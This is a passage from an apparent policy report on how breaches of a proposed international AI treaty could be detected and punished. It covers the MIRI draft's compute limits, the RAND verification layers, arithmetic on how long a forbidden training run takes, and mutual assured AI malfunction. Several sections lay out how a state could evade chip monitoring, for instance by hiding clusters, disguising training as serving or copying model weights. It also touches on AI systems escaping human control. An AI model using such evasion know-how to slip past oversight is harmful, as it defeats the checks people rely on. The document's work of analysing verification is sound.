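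The evidence on timing, judgment and the willingness to respond comes from historical cases. The German and North Korean cases show clearly that early or public discovery can fail to produce an effective response. Fewer cases support the claim that a firm and timely response secures compliance, and in the best of them, Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet leadership also changed.

Several of the more precise claims rest on theory alone, including those about the exact threshold for deterrence, the gain from random inspection dates, and how much false alarms weaken a state's reason to comply. To test them, researchers would need to know what governments believed about p and r when they considered a breach, and none of the studies described here measures this. Internal records such as Saddam Hussein's recordings come closest to showing these beliefs, but outsiders usually obtain such records only after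 a government has fallen.

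## What a breach of an AI treaty would look like, and how soon it could be seen

No treaty is known to limit the development of AI, so there is no record of compliance to study. In late 2026, there is a dialogue between the United States and China, a few voluntary understandings, and a number of proposals. The dialogue dates from September, when the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

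Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has described a way to check this. The same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

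None of this limits how anyone develops AI, so the only breaches available to study are breaches of treaties that people have proposed.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft gives specific numbers, which makes it a useful test case even for readers who doubt that prediction. Scher and colleagues call the numbers best guesses and accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

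Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, through a long series of calculations on specialised chips. The draft limits the total number of these calculations, or training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code, data and expected compute; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
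| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is below what leading developers already used in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The treaty would allow those models to remain and restrict only their further training.

The draft also covers chips, which it counts in units of one NVIDIA H100. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors and cameras monitor declared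 clusters continuously, along with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the monitors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The host must open the site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, compared with up to 120 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in the meantime officials from another party may search vehicles leaving it. But the decision requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was in the building. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. The draft also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors.

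The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each state, the same number that the United States suggested to the Soviet Union for test-ban inspections in 1960.

### What evidence each breach would leave

A large undeclared training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips working together for days or weeks, using electricity, giving off heat and exchanging a great deal of data. Daley considers this the best argument for monitoring compute, because the evidence can appear before the model is finished.

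Inspectors can look for hidden chips by comparing factory output and sales records with the register, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's imports of growth medium. Scher and colleagues point out that production is concentrated: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print them, and two or three firms dominate the memory. The method works less well for chips from China's growing domestic industry and for those sold before monitoring began, which makes the first declaration the hardest to check, as it was with North Korea's plutonium.

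An operator might instead train a model in a declared data centre, on chips that it says are only answering users' questions. The evidence would be a mismatch between the work the operator reports and the power, network traffic or computing time the chips use. With the methods of 2025, training requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so network traffic is a useful clue.

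Forbidden research may leave almost no physical evidence. The draft bans work that would make training much more efficient or allow it outside monitored sites, but a few people with ordinary computers could do some of that work. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and changes in employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for a government to keep track of many of them. The draft also limits monitored runs to an approved list of techniques, so inspectors might find unfamiliar methods in the code for a declared run.

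Stealing or copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory finds nothing missing. The traces are records of who opened the files and an unusually large transfer out of the data centre. If nobody notices these, the first sign may be that someone else is running the model.

### Six layers of verification

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself.

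| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its own activity | States must trust the chip's maker; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides check data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs trusted computers to repeat and check samples of the work |
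| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepts and cyber operations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The last three need little new technology and could start soonest. The others could probably be circumvented until engineers made substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

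The layers nearest to ready all depend partly on people, so they are less independent of one another. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 0.39, and if 500 know, it is over 0.99. But if the government picks staff so loyal that each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting, a project of 500 people is no easier to expose than the project of 50. Such loyalty would also make interviews less useful.

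An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), similarly concludes that physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Most of the other mechanisms would need years of research first, but Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor, attached to existing chips to check their work, in less than two years.

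They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but would be too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. This limit addresses one of the main problems in the study, that better distributed training methods could let several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each act as one.

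The two studies address a slightly different problem from the MIRI draft treaty. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, but a much smaller and shorter run can break the treaty's upper limit.

### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Training seldom achieves this, because chips wait for data and for each other. If they average 40 per cent, each contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the time for a run is

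training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

For 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, this gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. On 16 chips, the largest cluster that a state does not have to declare, the same run takes about five years. The table compares these times with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find clusters of each size.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the cluster |
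|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably easy to find |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | No duty to declare |

The times are approximate. Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise form of arithmetic and 50 per cent use of the chips, which shortens the 16-chip run to two years and would shorten the 1,000-chip run to about 12 days.

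The mid-sized clusters in the table pose the greatest risk for an inspector. A cluster of about 1,000 chips, for example, might escape notice and still finish within a month. Very large clusters can finish within days but are hard to hide, and tiny ones, though easy to hide, need years.

For detection to be timely, every step up to stopping the run must fit within those 29 days. Suppose suspicion arises on day 10. The draft gives the accused state five days to explain itself and then 24 hours to admit inspectors, so the inspectors arrive on day 16 if the council agrees at once. That leaves 13 days to establish the facts and stop the run. If the violator had used 10,000 chips, it would have finished the run a week before anyone became suspicious.

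Periodic visits would therefore have to be frequent. If judging and stopping a 29-day run takes 10 days, even inspectors who never miss anything must come at least every 19 days. If they came every 90 days and the violator chose its starting date at random, the chance of discovering the run in time would be 19/90, or about 0.21. A violator that started the day after a visit would not be discovered in time. Continuous monitoring removes the wait between visits at declared clusters, where inspectors can also have the power cut quickly. The 90-day register is no substitute at hidden clusters, because three 29-day runs fit between two updates. Informants also have less time to come forward. The project known to 50 people has a 0.39 chance of being exposed in a year, but only about a 0.04 chance during a 29-day run.

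But the run is only the last step. A state without hidden chips must first buy or divert them, equip a building and supply it with power. Inspectors who notice these preparations gain much more time, as they would with a secret reprocessing plant. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring instead, because chips have many valuable uses and they think tracking is feasible. Their draft still lets the council cap chip production to keep states from stockpiling chips for a breakout.

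### Better algorithms and more computing after training

These times assume that a given amount of compute always produces the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. After three years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 27. Training a model as capable as one that now requires 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about a day on 1,000 chips, and about two months instead of five years on 16 undeclared chips.

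This is why the draft bans some research, its most controversial provision. The historical trend comes from a period when thousands of people worked on the problem and often published their results, so a ban might slow progress considerably. If the yearly factor fell to 1.5, the 16 chips would still need about 18 months after three years at that rate. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

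The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. Repeated cuts would eventually bring ordinary consumer computers under the rules. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Computing after training also weakens the limit. Some recent models reach better answers by doing more calculation on each question, and Daley warns that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. A treaty that counts only training compute would miss them. Slow links between chips would not help much either, since they are meant to allow a finished model to run.

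Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research into better AI. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this difficulty to matter much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder the longer development continued before an agreement. They also set their thresholds around then. If the compute needed for a given result has kept falling threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, so the same limit already allows more capable models than it did when they chose it.

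### When better monitoring increases the fear of spying

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security to a more modest treaty than MIRI's. The United States and China could continue to develop AI, but each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This would warn each side of what the other was doing. He thinks the treaty could appeal to both only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that hoped to win a decisive advantage would have little reason to give its rival notice.

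To check compliance with an AI treaty, a monitor might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The same facts would show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of reports saying only that a laboratory is complying could show how often it runs experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from stored data years later.

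Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. With better analysis, inspectors can detect more breaches from the same data, but they can also extract more secrets, so the inspected state may release less.

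Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer to "is this state complying?" from all other information, and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley also wants independent teams to test claims that a treaty is easy to evade, using assumptions agreed beforehand, and to disclose their funding. Governments, companies and scientists would test monitoring equipment together, in short rounds, before negotiating positions hardened. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

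The argument relies on analogy, and the missile-factory sensor in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that good design can sometimes satisfy both sides. But the argument does expose a weakness in the MIRI draft. Under the draft, inspectors must protect secrets and can use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. That would help each government reach its own judgment, but it would also give each a legal route to information about its main rival, which is what Iraq feared from UNSCOM.

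### How far the comparison with uranium and chemicals holds

Chips resemble nuclear material in that they come from a few complicated factories, large quantities need conspicuous buildings, and a state can divert them from lawful work. They are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, which avoids the measurement error in plutonium accounting. Data centres pose the same difficulty as chemical plants, since the same equipment can serve both a forbidden run and ordinary business.

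Other parts of the comparison fail. A swab can reveal that someone enriched uranium in a building years earlier, but a chip carries no lasting mark of the calculations it has done. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. They know of no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Their objection concerns military AI and has less force against a treaty that only counts chips and operations, but it still applies to the choice of limit. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is based on the physics of a bomb, whereas nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

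AI treaties differ most from nuclear and chemical ones after a breach has succeeded. Each nuclear weapon requires its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and once Syria's declared chemicals were shipped abroad, Syria no longer had them. A finished AI model is a set of files that can be copied in hours and stored anywhere, so if the violator hands over the model, inspectors cannot confirm that no copies remain. Daley concludes that a system which finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the result "provides information, not a warning". But the violator still needs chips to run the model, so inspectors who track the hardware could limit how widely the model is used even after losing track of the files.

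## How states could respond to a breach of an AI treaty

If inspectors found hidden chips or a forbidden training run, other states would have to decide what to do about it, possibly within days.

### How much a violator might hope to gain

Deterrence works only if p × r, the violator's estimate of the chance that others detect its breach and respond, exceeds G/(G + C). In the earlier examples, the gain G was 4 and the penalty C was 16, so the threshold was 0.2. Suppose instead that the penalty is still 16, but a government expects AI to give it a decisive lead over every rival and values this at 144. The threshold is then 144/160, or 0.9. If p and r are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and deterrence fails. If p and r are equal, each would have to be about 0.95 to deter the breach.

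The government may also fear losing control of the system it builds. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.1. If it thinks losing control would be as bad as dominance would be good, its average gain is 0.9 × 144 − 0.1 × 144, or about 115, and the threshold falls only slightly, to 0.88. If it thinks losing control would be eight times as bad, the gain drops to 14.4 and the threshold to 0.47. At nine times as bad, the gain is zero, and the government has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching.

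This restraint works only on governments that fear losing control of AI. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 0.01 still has a threshold of 0.89, even if it also thinks that losing control would be eight times as bad. The state most likely to cheat is therefore the one least worried about the technology, and a treaty has to deter that state too.

A lead might also be brief. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would necessarily dominate the rest. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, and think it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Nuclear forces might also survive an attack by a country with better AI. If a lead is worth 2 a month and lasts six months, G is 12 and the threshold is about 0.43. If a rival steals the model after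 two months, G is 4 and the threshold falls back to 0.2.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a lead of a few months could be enough. They expect developers to hand AI research over to AI systems, which might then improve so fast that a small head start would become an enormous lead in ability. Nobody can yet show which view is right, and a government would act on the one it believed.

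### What each response could achieve

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, takes about 29 days on 1,000 H100 chips. The table compares how quickly different responses could take effect. The times are rough estimates because no state has used any of these measures to enforce an AI treaty.

| Response | Time to take effect | Who can carry it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
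| More intrusive inspection | Days | Treaty inspectors, if the state admits them | The state refuses or moves the chips first |
| Ending cloud services | Hours | The company that rents out the chips, or its government | The violator owns its data centres |
| Ending chip sales | Months or years | The few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them | The violator already has enough chips |
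| Sanctions | Months or years | The violator's trading partners | The run ends first, or some partners keep trading |
| Resuming development | Months | Another state with chips and researchers | It restarts the race the treaty was meant to stop |
| Sabotage | Hours or weeks, if prepared | States with strong intelligence and cyber forces | The violator repairs the damage or moves the work |
| Military strikes | Hours | States with long-range weapons | The violator retaliates or has hidden sites |

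The slower measures can punish a violator but can't stop a training run already under way. A ban on chip sales works slowly mainly because states can keep using the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even the lower figure would fill 100 clusters of 1,000 chips. A ban would do more harm to a violator that needed a much larger cluster for its next model or wanted to run a finished model for millions of users.

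Responding to a breach is much easier when a company breaks the rules without its government's approval. Police can enter the building and cut the power the same day. The MIRI draft requires states to halt and report any training run they discover over the limit, and to penalise people who do banned research. The other responses matter mainly when the government itself is cheating or is protecting a company that is.

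### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

Under the draft treaty, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Because consensus is required, the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection or a finding against itself.

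Article XII allows any party to take Protective Actions without going through the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is violating the treaty to build superintelligence or is about to. The party may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and normally the party must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the breach as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council reviews each one.

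Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treaties often leave such threats implicit, but they prefer to state them because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse less likely. MIRI's *Summary* adds that states that understood the danger might use force anyway, and presents the treaty's inspections and dispute procedures as a way to avoid that.

Some of these conditions would restrain a government less than they appear to. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model would therefore meet the condition for using force, although the proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike. The duty to try milder measures first does not apply in emergencies or when time is short. Since a forbidden training run may last only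 weeks, a government could claim this exception almost every time.

The promise not to retaliate is also weak. Article XII permits action against states outside the treaty, which have made no such promise, and even a party might retaliate if another country bombed its territory. If the Council later judged the action excessive, an attacker with a seat on the Council could presumably block any penalty.

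The draft makes leaving the treaty much harder than leaving the NPT. A party must give 12 months' notice and, within that period, remove its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. These rules are meant to stop a state from building up its capacity as a member and then withdrawing, but a state that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up the chips and equipment it needs. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT.

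### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could deter one another from building superintelligence even without a treaty. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, starting with covert interference and possibly moving up to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. To make this less dangerous, governments would tell each other which steps they would take, place data centres far from cities and allow some outside monitoring.

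Under MAIM, states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many comparisons with nuclear weapons are therefore misplaced. A state can sabotage a data centre without having forces that could survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

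Critics doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counts of chips and data centres miss improvements in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Monitors could also raise false alarms, for example by treating chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as evidence of a bid for superintelligence. Each side might then attack early because it expected the other to do so. Spying could make matters worse, since spies who monitor a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

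Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that MAIM's proposals for monitoring and communication would reduce them. This is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that the monitoring would work. A government that had publicly committed to sabotage might also find it harder to ignore a warning that could be false.

The threat might also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An attack might also achieve little, because the victim could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very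 resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer down. They also expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as they come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression. Current data centres do look vulnerable, but there is little evidence that a nuclear-armed victim would react as Hendrycks and Khoja predict.

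Even a successful strike could leave the attacker knowing less about the other state's AI program, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did with its nuclear program. The strike could end inspections, and the target state could move any surviving chips to smaller hidden sites.

The third dispute is over red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so a developer could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one clear line, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They report an objection from David Abecassis, one of the MIRI draft's authors, that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They answer that it would take months or years according to most projections,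 and that states could agree on earlier lines if they could monitor them.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness about what would trigger a response, since American threats to respond to a destructive cyberattack seem to work without an exact threshold. Vagueness helps a government discourage several kinds of attack. It helps less when the other side wants to know how to comply, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

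A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by setting a limit that both sides can measure. The limit on training compute in the MIRI draft is far clearer than "close to superintelligence", though a state could still work just below it, and compute is only a rough guide to danger. A treaty would also make a forbidden training run illegitimate, whereas today most governments regard training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

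### Responses that come too late or cost too much

Suppose a violator expects a 0.95 chance that others will eventually discover its project, but only a 0.5 chance that they will discover it before the project is finished. If it also expects the finished system to make it too powerful to punish, only discovery before completion counts. The product p × r can then be no higher than 0.5, well below a threshold of 0.9.

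The treaty's low training limit gives other states some protection. Many existing models exceed the limit and are not superintelligent, so a violator would probably need several forbidden runs of increasing size to build one that is. If the project needs five runs and other states have a 0.4 chance of stopping it during each, the chance that they stop it before the end is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. This assumes that the chances are independent. A violator that has hidden its first run from satellites and informants may be able to hide the later ones in the same place.

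Even a timely response can leave the violator with little to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is attacked. In the model, C is then close to zero and the threshold close to 1, as with any purely restorative response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that its defiance would justify harsher measures. Their reply is convincing only if other governments would take those measures.

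Resuming development is also a restorative response, but it may harm the state that chooses it. Suppose a government rates the harm of letting its rival win at 100. Racing would prevent that harm but add a 0.2 chance of a catastrophe rated at 1,000. The expected harm from racing is then 200, so the government does better not to race. If it put the added chance of catastrophe at 0.05, the expected harm would be only 50 and its threat to race would be believable. A government that fears superintelligence more therefore has a stronger reason to sign the treaty, but its threat to respond to a breach by resuming development is less believable. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to compare the risk of a rival's secret project with the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

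Preparing for an AI race is also difficult. In 1963, the United States could keep a nuclear test site ready without breaking the test ban. But a government that kept a team of researchers ready to build better AI would have to let them practise, and much of that practice would be banned research. Sabotage avoids this problem because it slows the violator without speeding up anyone else, though it risks war.

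The United States and China, the strongest parties, can also protect themselves from enforcement. They can block decisions in the MIRI draft's Executive Council, and they have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the UN Security Council. Article XII lets other parties act without permission, but few would attack either country. Enforcement against a third state would be more convincing if Washington and Beijing acted together, since they could cut off its chips, trade and cloud services at the same time. Scher and colleagues think the next state would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China, which leaves time for slower measures. Deterrence between Washington and Beijing would depend on how much each valued the treaty and what each could do alone.

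### Building the penalty into the treaty

Negotiators could shorten the delay in responding to a breach by agreeing on consequences in advance. The MIRI draft gives its Council a list of options but does not tie any of them to a particular breach. A more precise treaty might require a 30-day shutdown of a declared data centre that slightly exceeded its limit, and the permanent surrender of the chips in a hidden data centre. Governments would then only have to establish what had happened. The penalty for a large breach would still have to be much greater than for a small one, or a violator would have no reason to stop at the small one.

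An automatic cut-off would go further. Scher and colleagues mention several options that they left out of their draft. New chips could contain locks that stop them working unless several states keep approving their licences. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left the treaty.

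Expiring licences resemble the snapback rule in the Iran deal, because the violator needs other states' consent to continue. If licences last seven days, refusing to renew one stops a cluster within a week, in time to interrupt a 29-day run. But if each weekly renewal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistakenly refused, a complying state has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shutdown a year. Such a mistake is easy to correct by restoring the licence, which would not be possible with a switch that destroys chips.

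A state that wanted to win the race might also use such devices to disable its rival's chips and then start training. Hackers might learn to operate the switches, or a violator might bypass them. Existing chips have no such locks, and Scher and colleagues doubt that these chips' security features could withstand a determined government. A state able to make its own chips could leave the locks out. Licences would therefore work best on declared clusters, and inspectors would still have to look for hidden ones.

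Another design treats refusing an inspection as a breach in itself, so governments can prove a breach without knowing what was happening inside, by showing that inspectors could not get in. The MIRI draft does this for declared activities. Inspectors can deny permission for a monitored run if the operator withholds its data, and operators must switch off chips that monitors cannot check. The draft sets no automatic penalty for refusal at an undeclared site, although this is where a violator would most want to keep inspectors out.

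The penalty for refusing an inspection must be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst breach the state could be hiding, or violators will refuse. This would be hard on a state that refuses in order to protect an innocent secret, as Iraq may partly have done in the 1990s. Inspectors could reduce the problem by first offering less intrusive checks, such as measuring a building's power supply from outside, and treating refusal as a breach only if the state rejects every option.

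Graduated steps help limit the harm from false alarms but may take too long. In the earlier example of a 29-day run, inspectors arrived with 13 days left, and three steps of five days each would take 15. The first step would therefore have to stop the run, for instance by cutting power to the cluster while inspectors examine it. An innocent operator would lose some days of work and could claim compensation. Sanctions and the seizure of chips could wait until a breach was confirmed, because delay would no longer help the violator. States could then start with the steps that are easiest to reverse. Cutting the power works at a declared data centre, but at a hidden one, outsiders might be unable to do so without sabotage or force.

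### The case against any AI treaty

Sceptics can use the deterrence condition to argue against any treaty. If governments think a lead in AI would be decisive, no realistic enforcement will reach a threshold of 0.9. If they think it wouldn't, they have less reason to give up better AI. This argument leaves out the fear of losing control of AI, which gives governments a reason to want a treaty and lowers G. But a treaty then depends on each government having that fear and believing that the other has it too.

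A treaty like MIRI's would also have drawbacks even if everybody complied. Scher and colleagues list the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, harm to industry and financial markets, and the danger that governments would misuse their new surveillance powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could accept all their points about verification and still reject the treaty.

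Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States may not want an agreement that preserves the present balance of power, because it might hope to use AI to make the world more democratic. Negotiating under a Chinese threat of sabotage could also look like giving in to blackmail. They describe an alternative in which the United States protects its data centres, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secret and heavily defended race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. China could adopt the same policy, and each government would then have to guess how close the other was to winning.
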